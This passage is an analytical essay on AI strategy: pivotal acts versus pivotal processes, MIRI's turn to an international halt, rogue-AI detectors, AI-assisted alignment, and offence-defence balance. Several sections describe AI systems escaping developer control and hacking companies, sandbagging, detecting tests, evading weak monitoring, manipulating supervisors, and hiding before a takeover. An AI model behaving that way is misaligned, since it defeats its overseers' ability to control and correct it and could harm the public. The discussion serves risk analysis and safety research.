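Critch doesn't want the world to be helpless if an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. He accepts the idea that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics and don't require a nuclear explosion. But he thinks it's a bad idea for AGI developers to be the ones planning to build such tools.

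He supports the first idea because a weapon aimed at hardware does much less damage than bombs or mass manipulation. He suspects that well-intentioned people reach the second idea for the same reason, without asking who should hold the weapon. An AI company that holds it competes with the companies it might attack, so those companies can't easily tell whether it is responding to an emergency or trying to win the market.

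Giving the weapon to governments would remove this conflict of interest but not all of the fear, because countries compete too. Critch's example includes an attack on another country's AGI project. A government that secretly prepared to disable a rival's data centres would cause much the same alarm as a company would. The case for Idea A therefore depends on public rules about when anyone may use the weapon, and on requiring several parties to agree.

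### Many steps by many institutions

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, appeared in June 2022, shortly after Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs to change course, and that any AI strong enough to stop all the others would be dangerous. Unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes from this danger that no company or AI should try to change the world's course alone. He proposes a pivotal process instead, in which many institutions reach the same result through many separate steps.

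As an example, he imagines an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, is much more secure, and a network of EMP emitters can disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if, say, some companies designed the emitters and various governments decided to install them in their own territory.

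Critch thinks the process is safer because it can happen piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier in some ways, because nobody would keep alarming others by trying to transform the world alone, and no company would need to hire people who think like "villains", a phrase he borrows from the researcher John Wentworth. He concedes that coordinating so many institutions would be difficult, and doesn't predict that they will succeed.

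Vitalik Buterin's plan for halting AI hardware relies on three international bodies and is close to what Critch has in mind. No single company would carry out the shutdown, and companies would know the rules in advance.

### What the immune system would have to do

Yudkowsky replied to the second post by asking what "way more secure" meant, and whether AGIs with superhuman skill at security would have to rewrite all the world's software. He also asked who would run the emitters and monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone inspect their computers. He suspected that the honest answers would involve something like a world dictatorship. He argued that Critch's proposal was too vague for anyone to call it less frightening than burning all GPUs.

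Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would be enough, because he wanted to discuss how people might bring it about. So Yudkowsky's questions don't refute the distinction between an act and a process. But they do show that dividing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the need for force, because somebody still has to deal with the country that refuses.

The technical problems are serious too. In the same discussion, a commenter who worked on hardware and software systems explained that people can already build computers that are extremely hard to hack. Such a computer runs fixed code, accepts only a few kinds of message, and may have two others checking its results. A computer that looks for a rogue AI can't be so isolated, because it has to examine whatever the AI might send. Another commenter described four ways to build the detector and a problem with each.

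| Detector | Problem |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate and quick to act | It shuts down practically every computer |
| Inaccurate and slow to act | A rogue AI can escape notice |
| Accurate, with software that never changes | Its designers had to get it right without testing it on the newest AIs |
| Accurate, with regular updates | A rogue AI can attack the people and systems that supply the updates |

Even a very accurate detector would make mistakes at this scale. If it checked a billion devices every day and wrongly flagged one in a hundred million, it would raise ten false alarms a day, and each could lead to the destruction of somebody's equipment. The first commenter wanted people to review every alarm, but doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any recognisable behaviour. The commenter also thought that non-nuclear EMP weapons still rely on explosives, in which case using one on another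 country would look much like a missile strike.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI was happy to discuss pivotal processes but didn't want to rule out pivotal acts. He expected that something fairly sudden and local would be necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting every GPU. He also worried that plans with many participants would have hidden flaws and move too slowly.

Bensinger pointed out that a "safer" project can mean one that is less likely to cause a disaster itself or one that makes a disaster less likely overall. A project that gives up pivotal acts may be safer in the first sense but make a disaster more likely overall. Similarly, when American regulators blocked many Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing led to far more harm. Bensinger wanted to slow the AI field as a whole, but not a careful project that was already building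 and aligning an AGI, because any unnecessary delay would leave that project less time for safety.

Another commenter thought the idea of a pivotal act made people overlook gradual changes, such as persuading 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If a fifth of the remaining careless developers were persuaded every year, about a third would still be careless after five years and about a tenth after ten. That would greatly reduce the danger if the world can survive a few careless projects, but not if a single one can kill everyone.

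### Is "humanity should do X" a plan?

A commenter on Critch's first post summed up a common complaint: "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favour pivotal acts generally imagine a world like that of 2022, in which they worry about AGI and most institutions don't. Telling them that stopping dangerous AI is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. The commenter agreed with Critch about the dangers of advocating aggressive action, but said its supporters hadn't made a logical mistake and were just much more pessimistic about persuading governments.

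This seems right. Critch shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the two steps he accepts, but it does follow if one adds that nobody else will act in time. So the question is how governments react to evidence. Other critics gave the discouraging example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Its risk is far easier to understand than AGI's, and much less money depends on it, yet the world hadn't banned it.

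Another commenter suggested that technical skill can make up for a plan's lack of political skill, and vice versa. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need anyone's support, while a ruler of the whole world could stop dangerous AI without building any. Real plans need some of both. The commenter added that a sudden shock can change politicians' priorities, even though it doesn't make them wiser, so it helps to have proposals ready. ChatGPT's release in late November 2022 turned out to be such a shock.

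### Was the original plan already a mistake?

MIRI's early plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI predates the term "pivotal act" but raises many of the same problems. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai gives five reasons why people could have recognised the plan as bad at the time, even if alignment had turned out to be easy. He therefore rejects the defence that the plan was worth trying because nobody knew how hard alignment would be and it might have been easy.

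1. MIRI was relying on its own new and controversial theory of what morality is.
2. A small team couldn't have found all the hidden safety problems in time.
3. If the plan had worked, a small group would have had the power to alter or destroy the world.
4. Most people wouldn't have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it.
5. The plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people calling for a pause to get attention and money.

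The second reason would make the plan either pointless or reckless. Dai argues that a small team could never have justified enough confidence to switch its AI on. A cautious team would therefore have left it off, and a team that switched it on anyway would have taken a risk it couldn't justify.

Steven Byrnes replied that the first four problems would affect almost any AGI project. He thought an international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would be fairer but would probably turn out no better than MIRI's, and perhaps much worse. It too would have to rely on disputed philosophy and would miss hidden dangers, and its leading staff would still end up with enormous power.

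Byrnes also questioned the claim that MIRI had started a race. He distinguished its plan to build an AI from Yudkowsky's efforts to interest people in the subject. According to an article that Dai cites, Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky could have done both without planning to build an AI himself. Byrnes guessed that Hassabis had expected MIRI to fail at building anything powerful, and so had no reason to race against it. Another participant asked Dai for evidence that MIRI's plan had caused others to join the race. There is fairly good evidence linking Yudkowsky's publicity to the race, but any link to his plan is still a guess.

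Another reply is that MIRI was capable of stopping. In a comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Oliver Habryka quoted Carl Shulman's prediction, made 14 years earlier, that a small, careful team would have high standards of proof and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. Habryka thought events had confirmed this, since MIRI did some confidential research, realised it wasn't going to work and gave up. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee still considered the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

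The debate continued in the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment. The post's author thought it crucial that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". MIRI wanted to understand the basic theory of intelligent agents before building one, instead of spending a lot of money on systems it didn't understand, so its failure left no dangerous machine behind. Dai and the author also disagreed about how long the plan had lasted. Dai believed MIRI was still pursuing a version of it in 2016, partly because a former employee had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt at AGI.

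The argument that MIRI would have stopped defends its conduct better than its plan. Dai feared a team that almost succeeds and wrongly believes its AI is safe. He considered it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas "instead fell wide of the mark", since he thought MIRI might otherwise have destroyed the world. MIRI's decision to give up a method that clearly wasn't working is weak evidence that it would have resisted one that seemed to work.

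Some participants ended up with fairly similar views. One defender of the plan wrote that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone is going to build it anyway, it might be right for a group with a real solution to do it first. Dai wouldn't endorse even this, because people tend to think that they are careful and others are reckless.

### MIRI turns to governments

In 2023 MIRI made an international halt its main goal, a decision its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in a January 2024 strategy update. MIRI wanted the major governments to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users.

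Only a little earlier, MIRI's leaders had thought this was hopeless. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, his 2022 defense of pivotal acts, Nate Soares wrote that a single worldwide project for all AGI-relevant work wasn't attainable, though more modest cooperation might be. MIRI then lost more of its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Politicians and the public also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would.

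Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME* called for a worldwide moratorium and was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Later that year, Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

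This partly supports Critch's prediction that surprising abilities would persuade outsiders. But they were persuaded by a company's public release of a product rather than by private warnings to a few influential people. The release brought attention rather than a halt, and it encouraged other companies to compete.

MIRI remained pessimistic. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the institute as more hopeful about agreements between governments, but only "relatively speaking". By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments worked together to suspend the most advanced AI research.

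Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite moratorium on all large new training runs, with "actual teeth". If governments weren't ready for this, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to close a dangerous project or stop the whole field later. This proposal is very similar to Critch's Idea A. MIRI and Critch now agreed that governments should have the ability to shut down AI.

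MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the institute's new priorities. In a note to the strategy update, she argued that MIRI could contribute more in the long run through research, especially on safety standards. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation. Her doubts about regulation were reasonable, because MIRI expected AGI fairly soon, which left little time to negotiate a treaty. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median forecast among the MIRI researchers who answered was that AGI was nine years away.

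MIRI also disagreed with people who wanted one country to stay ahead. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) summarised Bensinger's reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just called for the United States to reach superintelligence first. Bensinger wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence.

### Why it might not matter who wins

Yudkowsky and Soares defended the halt at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a short piece in the book's online supplement, argues that the good guys shouldn't hurry ahead, because present methods don't produce AIs that do what their developers intend. Developers would normally learn how to fix this by trial and error, but with superintelligence they can't risk an error.

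The supplement compares AI engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor. Physicists understood the reactor well, and its operators had a careful safety manual, which they neglected. Nobody understands the inside of an AI well enough to write such a manual. A developer's good intentions therefore make no difference, since "the AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest."

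Soares had also written in 2022 that it shouldn't matter who builds the first aligned AGI, but his reason then was that any group doing the job properly would leave the larger decisions to others. The reason given in the book is that no group can build one at all.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* takes a milder view and treats victory by the good guys as second-best but still worth having. It also questions how much the winner's identity would matter if the AI were aligned. It argues that China's leader imprisoned Uyghurs because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a superintelligence. This is too reassuring, because a ruler with nothing to fear might still be cruel, or indifferent to people who no longer had any power.

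How much it matters who wins the race depends mainly on how likely a careful developer is to fail. If a careful developer has a 99% chance of causing extinction and a careless one 99.9%, it makes little sense to risk a war over which of them wins. If the figures are 20% and 60%, a careful winner lowers the risk by 40 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares assume odds like the first pair, while people who want a careful company to lead assume odds closer to the second. But even a 20% chance of extinction is a strong reason to prefer a halt, if a halt is possible.

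### What survived of the original argument

MIRI's call for a halt keeps more of the case for a pivotal act than it may seem to.

| | Pivotal act by a developer | International halt |
|---|---|---|
| Can one unaligned AGI cause a catastrophe? | Yes | Yes |
| Does somebody have to stop every dangerous project? | Yes | Yes |
| Who stops them? | The first developer with an aligned AGI | Governments, by agreement |
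| Does anyone have to align an AGI first? | Yes | No |
| Does it help if a careful developer leads? | Yes, the plan requires it | No |
| What is the extra time for? | Solving alignment without a race | Solving alignment without a race, perhaps after making people more intelligent |

MIRI dropped the claim that an AI should stop rivals, so its plan no longer requires trusting a small group that controls the AI. But it also replaced a local strategy with one that needs the cooperation of most of the world's powerful governments, and by Yudkowsky's own earlier argument a single defector could defeat it. He insists on enforcement because a halt requires stopping defectors as well as persuading everyone else.

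The bottom row of the table also puts MIRI close to Dai, who had recommended delaying AI and raising more intelligent people. Yudkowsky and Soares now think humanity, at its present level of ability, shouldn't try to align a superintelligence and should improve human intelligence first. MIRI still hopes people will eventually build superintelligence, and would consider it an enormous tragedy if they never did.

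Habryka describes an international ban as a pivotal act. It would qualify under Arbital's definition if it lasted long enough for people to solve the problem, though it wouldn't require an AGI. Critch's objections to secret plans and private force apply much less to a treaty that governments negotiate in public. But a country that refused to sign would still have reason to fear those that signed, and might rush to finish its AGI before they could stop it.

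## Is any pivotal act strong enough to work and safe enough to attempt?

A pivotal act has to stop every other developer from building dangerous AI, and the AI that performs it has to be safe enough to switch on. Many people hoped to meet both requirements with a weak pivotal act, in which an AI too limited to hurt anyone prevents all the dangerous ones from being built. In the seventh point of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that nobody has found such an act because "nothing like that exists", and that there is no reason why it should.

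Yudkowsky argues that the other developers don't want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as the people who want to stop them. If those people can't do it without an AI, they must rely on one that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves. He thinks weakness alone would no longer keep such an AI safe, and he compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the features that keep it stable.

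His example of an act that is too weak is releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He thought this would be "cool" but wouldn't stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He also doubted that developers could give an AI only the one dangerous skill it needs. His analogy was that an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the same methods work for both.

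### What a counterexample would need

To refute Yudkowsky, someone would have to name an act that an AI could perform without being capable of causing a catastrophe. The act would have to keep everyone else from building an unaligned AGI, or at least delay them until people knew how to align one. It would also have to be something people can't do without the AI, since otherwise they should do it themselves.

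An AI can do things that no person has managed and still be fairly harmless. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years when Levent Alpöge found a proof with Claude in November 2026, but an AI that can help prove theorems can't necessarily defeat an army. So a task that people can't do doesn't necessarily require a dangerous AI. Stopping rival developers, however, means overcoming their resistance. They can hide their computers, replace them or ask a government for protection, and an AI that overcomes all this needs much broader abilities than proving theorems requires. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore more convincing about stopping rival developers than as a general rule.

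The answer also depends on how much the AI has to do alone. If it only has to help, and researchers or governments do the rest, a much weaker system might be enough.

### Faster or cleverer researchers

The fifty uploaded researchers in Arbital's example wouldn't have to attack anybody. At 10,000 times normal speed, a three-month lead would give them 2,500 years to think about alignment, so even the short leads of 2026 would be ample.

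The difficulty lies in creating them. Arbital's brain scanner requires an AI that can build extremely small machines, and an AI with permission to build such machines comes first on Yudkowsky's list of systems that people must align correctly on the first attempt. Such an AI would be powerful even if its developers kept it from modelling human minds. Neuroscientists might conceivably build the scanner without an AGI, but they would have to finish before anyone built an AGI. The researchers' solution also wouldn't stop a rival who declined to use it.

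Making people more intelligent by selecting embryos requires no dangerous AI, but it is slow. Children whose parents did this in 2027 would be about twenty in 2048. Unless something else held AI back, they would probably grow up too late to help, which is why Wei Dai and MIRI combine the idea with a delay or a halt. An AI might find a faster treatment that works on adults, but it would need to be extremely good at biology, and an AI that can redesign a brain can probably also design a disease.

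### Evidence that persuades governments

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thought aligned AIs could reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive alone. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow. For example, an escaped AI would find it harder to earn money or take over computers if aligned AIs were already doing the easy jobs and had repaired the insecure machines.

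Producing evidence requires the least capable AI. A weak system that tries to deceive its developers does little harm, but the attempt is still evidence of what a stronger system might do. This makes producing evidence the best candidate for a weak pivotal act, as long as the people who see the evidence are willing and able to stop others from building dangerous AI.

Christiano thought political solutions were a better bet than an AI with overwhelming power. A company that could force the whole world to give up its powerful computers could also force it to accept anything else, so governments would rightly see the company as a threat to their existence. He believed Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how difficult a secret takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. A political solution would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gave it much better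 odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving at all. Someone who gives humanity a 2% chance of survival can't dismiss a treaty merely because it has a 5% chance of success.

MIRI has since moved towards this view. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

Yet Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky about much of what could go wrong. He expected no strong consensus about the danger until AIs already posed a meaningful risk of extinction each year, and he thought governments might respond uselessly even then. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, but Covid made him less confident.

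The events of 2026 provide a partial test. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that AI agents inside OpenAI escaped their developers' control in May and reached the internet, and that some of them hacked other companies in July. OpenAI didn't give a public account until the end of July, and in August it emerged that the first announcements had greatly understated how serious the events were. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed part of their training to improve safety. Several researchers and industry leaders concluded that AI development as a whole should slow down soon.

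So evidence from AIs that were too weak to cause a catastrophe changed the minds of people who build AI, but it hasn't stopped them from building it. Cotra also warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control, and that companies may simply have trained their models to do well on alignment tests. A government that sees an accident may still be unable to tell which systems are safe, which it would need to know to decide what to allow.

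### Letting AIs solve alignment

Christiano expected AIs to become useful for alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous. They would start by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He thought that by the time they could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly accelerate alignment work. He thought AIs would improve themselves through the same kind of research that people do, so he didn't expect a sudden moment when one becomes clever enough to do it.

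Yudkowsky doubts that people could check the AIs' work. Researchers who can't solve alignment themselves may fail to recognise a wrong solution, especially if the AI tries to persuade them to accept it. Christiano answers that in almost every field, checking is much easier than inventing. He adds that developers would train such an AI mainly to do research, so it would probably be better at research than at manipulating its supervisors.

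But checking often means trying something out. Engineers can load a model of a bridge until it breaks, but nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence stays obedient once it is able to take over. Christiano accepts that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but thinks researchers can learn a great deal beforehand from experiments on weaker systems. The AIs might also underperform on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which an AI does slightly worse work across many tasks, and concludes that the company could probably limit the harm.

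Faster research doesn't help if it speeds up everything equally. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at the present pace and a dangerous AGI needs five. If AIs double the speed of both, the AGI arrives after two and a half years and the alignment solution after five. For the two to arrive together, alignment research would have to speed up twice as much as AGI research. A developer could assign most of its AIs to alignment, but a company with rivals a few months behind can't do this for long without losing its lead.

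The doubling that Christiano wrote about seems to have happened. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's AIs were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it adds that they may already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

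This supports Christiano's view that AIs become very useful to researchers before they become catastrophic. It doesn't show that alignment is benefiting as much as everything else, because the doubling is in how quickly the AIs become more capable.

Another difficulty, raised in a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, is stopping at an AI that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. Developers would have to keep their AIs at that level until the alignment work was finished. Christiano thought the time between AIs having a large impact and AIs transforming the world beyond recognition would probably be years, but possibly only months.

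### How long the act would have to last

Destroying all the world's AI chips would delay other developers only until they replaced the chips. To prevent that, whoever did it would have to monitor chip factories indefinitely. Enforcement would also get harder as algorithms improved. Suppose an authority bans every computer with more than a thousandth of the computing power now needed to train an AGI. If better algorithms halve the power needed each year, a legal computer will be enough after ten years, because ten halvings reduce the requirement by a factor of 1,024. The authority would therefore have to lower its limit every year, and eventually inspect ordinary machines, unless it also controlled research on algorithms.

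An organisation that inspects other people's property, decides what research is legal and uses force against those who disobey is a kind of government. It would need ways to correct its mistakes and replace its leaders, which a company with a powerful AI lacks. This complicates Nate Soares's suggestion that a small group could end the acute risk period and then leave the larger decisions to others. The group could step aside only if somebody else took over the enforcement. If it left enforcement to the AI, a system meant for one limited task would remain in power indefinitely and begin to resemble the sovereign AI that MIRI had decided was too difficult to attempt first.

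Treaty enforcement would also take time to set up. *Please don't win the AI race* describes enforcing a moratorium between the United States and China as a matter of years rather than days. With enough time, other countries could join, and governments could double-check apparent violations before anyone considered a nuclear response.

Even an act that permanently removed every rival might not give people much time. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* illustrates this with a group of researchers who have artificially increased their own intelligence. They build a limited AI that uploads them, protects them from all other projects and keeps them calm and sane. A majority of them can vote to launch a sovereign or to take away a member's vote. They intend to study the sovereign's proposed goals for as long as necessary.

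Then the most recently enhanced members realise that the latest treatment has changed their values. The others could find out at any time and exclude them. If they want the sovereign to protect something only they care about, they have to get it launched before they are found out. They are also the most capable members of the group, so they may well persuade the others to hurry. They could even argue truthfully that waiting is dangerous, because the next treatment might change people's values for the worse.

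The group might then launch a sovereign whose goals have a serious flaw that nobody has found. Being good at making an AI pursue a goal doesn't necessarily make someone good at judging the goal. For years nobody noticed that one published proposal for combining everybody's wishes gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

The story depends on many details, each of which makes it less likely. A simpler example in the same post is more convincing. In it, the public controls the limited AI and can launch a sovereign only with a two-thirds majority in a referendum. If 70% of voters favour a particular design and that share falls by one percentage point a year, its supporters have a little over three years to launch it. A compulsory fifty-year waiting period would remove the reason to hurry, but the same majority would have a strong reason to abolish it.

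### If nobody gets far ahead

In a LessWrong essay, alignment researcher Seth Herd considers what might happen if people solve alignment but AI improves fairly gradually. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, because that is probably easier to achieve than giving them good values of their own, and because the owners will like having power. Such an AI would lack the technology to destroy chips everywhere, so it would have to sabotage rival projects by more conventional means, such as hacking, and then watch for new ones. The attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war. A company might not dare to try it, and while a government might be bolder, its involvement would make war more likely.

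If nobody attempts a pivotal act, more and more people will own an AGI that can improve itself. Herd fears that one of them will eventually tell their AGI to hide, become stronger and take over. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which everybody would be better off if they all held back, but whoever attacks first wins. If each owner has a 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of an attack within ten years is 26% with three owners and 63% with ten.

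One commenter saw a contradiction in this. If the first attacker can defeat everyone else, a well-meaning owner could too, so a pivotal act would be possible. If others can resist or rebuild, the attacker shouldn't be able to win either. The reply was that a pivotal act can be possible but very difficult and bloody, so decent people might put it off until somebody worse went first. This answers the objection fairly well, because a ruthless owner can accept destruction that a well-meaning one would not.

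Other commenters were more hopeful. One expected the AIs to warn their owners that fighting would be disastrous and to propose ways to cooperate. Another suggested that deterrence might become stronger with more participants, since an attacker would have to fear all of them. Herd thought the world could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if only a handful of governments had AGIs. He mainly hoped that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI would understand the danger, then declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits to persuade other governments to join. The AGI would help enforce the moratorium, ideally with very little force.

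The short leads of late 2026 mostly fit Herd's assumption of gradual progress, but AI's help with research could lengthen them. If a developer with a three-month lead improves twice as fast as its rivals for a year, the rivals will then need 15 months at their own pace to reach its level. But if the rivals get the same speedup three months after the leader, they will still be only three months behind. Epoch AI estimates that the average lag of open-weight models has grown only slightly, which looks much more like the second case.

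It is hard to judge how easily rivals could copy the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it because it might help other developers go faster, which suggests that the company thinks its rivals could copy at least some of what it does. METR also cautions that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

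Better AIs can do more AI research, which should lead to still better AIs. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's report convinced him that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. A developer might therefore gain an overwhelming lead, but it would be rash to base a plan on getting one.

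### Would anyone trust the AI?

A developer with a large enough lead would still need an AI it could trust with enormous power. In its August risk report, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also lists reasons for doubt. For example, the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, or might detect tests more often than it thinks.

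Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

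They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The July models were therefore safe largely because they were weak, and Yudkowsky says a pivotal act can't have that kind of safety. An AI that could stop every other developer would be far more capable, so its makers would have to rely on its alignment. Outside reviewers couldn't confirm the alignment of even the weaker models. Some of Anthropic's own researchers have similar worries. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

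## Can defence keep up when attackers also have AI?

Defensive acceleration doesn't require an AI that can stop every other developer, but it works only if defenders can keep up with attackers who also have AI. Most of the evidence on this comes from computer security, where both sides began using very capable models in 2026.

### How the balance shifts when both sides invest more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) uses a definition of the offence-defence balance from international relations, the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". If a defender has to spend three dollars to stop each dollar's worth of attack, the balance favours offence, but a defender with ten times the attacker's budget can still be safe.

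Other writers use "offence-defence balance" to mean how much damage an attack does, or how easily one side can coerce the other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because people should push it towards defence in any case. That is sensible advice for a security department, but anyone choosing between defensive acceleration and a worldwide halt needs an answer, because the defences have to be good enough and not just better than before.

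Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally, the effects often don't cancel out. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains, they found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers while overall investment is low, and defenders once it is high.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Defenders immediately fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the ones defenders missed.

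| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use, on average | Chance that they have at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better searching helps the attackers first, raising the number of flaws they can use from 9 to 25, and then helps the defenders. But an attacker who needs only one way in keeps the advantage until the defenders have found nearly all the flaws.

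The result also depends heavily on how many flaws defenders repair. If they repair only half of the flaws they find, attackers have about 10 usable flaws when each side finds 10%, 38 when each finds half, and 50 when each finds 99%, so the shift towards defence never happens. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly argues that companies benefit from the high-investment case only if they actually invest.

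Some weapons don't follow this pattern. If interceptors stop 90% of incoming missiles, one missile out of ten gets through. With 100 missiles and ten times as many interceptors, ten get through and do much more damage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied a great deal between technologies, and that missiles probably favour offence. So a good result for software wouldn't tell us much about biology.

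### Can aligned AIs copy whatever works?

Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption gives a more general reason for hope. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy, since an extra move never hurts.

Christiano applied a similar idea to AI in 2019. Suppose people with aligned AIs control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The aligned AIs can copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence, such as investing money, inventing weapons or finding allies, and they have 99 times the resources. People with aligned AIs should therefore keep roughly 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano also listed many ways in which the assumption that aligned AIs can copy these strategies could fail.

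One difficulty for defence is that the attacker may be willing to risk destroying everything. Imagine two sides, each with a weapon that has a 55% chance of bringing victory and a 45% chance of killing everybody. If neither uses it, each side has an even chance of winning. A side that cares only about winning will use the weapon, because doing so raises its chance from 50% to 55%.

The careful side values its own victory at 10, its rival's at 6 and everyone's death at 0. If it waits, the rival attacks, leaving the careful side with an expected value of 0.55 × 6, or 3.3. Attacking first has an expected value of 5.5, and surrendering gives it 6. By its own standards, it therefore does best to surrender, even though it has the same weapon as its ruthless rival and could attack first.

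Threats work in a similar way. An AI that doesn't care about people can threaten to kill millions of them unless it gets what it wants, and its opponents can't usefully threaten the same in return. They could make threats less attractive by refusing ever to give in, but they would have to be prepared for the AI to carry one out.

Safety may also put aligned AIs at a disadvantage. An aligned AI that checks its plans with people will be slower than one that doesn't, and people may reject a good plan because they can't understand it. If aligned AIs start with 90% of all resources and double them every year, while unaligned AIs start with the rest and triple theirs, the unaligned AIs catch up after about five and a half years. If the unaligned AIs' resources grow by a factor of only 2.1 a year, catching up takes 45 years. A small disadvantage would leave plenty of time to find the unaligned AIs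 and stop them, but a large one might not.

Defenders can't copy a strategy they don't know about. An unaligned AI could hide until it was ready for a single overwhelming attack, and the defenders might learn of its plan too late to respond.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even if people solve alignment, AIs with good values might lose to "locust-like" ones that want only to grow, because caring about anything else uses up resources. This is a problem for the distant future more than for the first years of AGI, when the argument for defence depends mostly on whether defenders have far more resources, notice attacks early and can be careful without falling behind.

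### Breaking into a well-defended network

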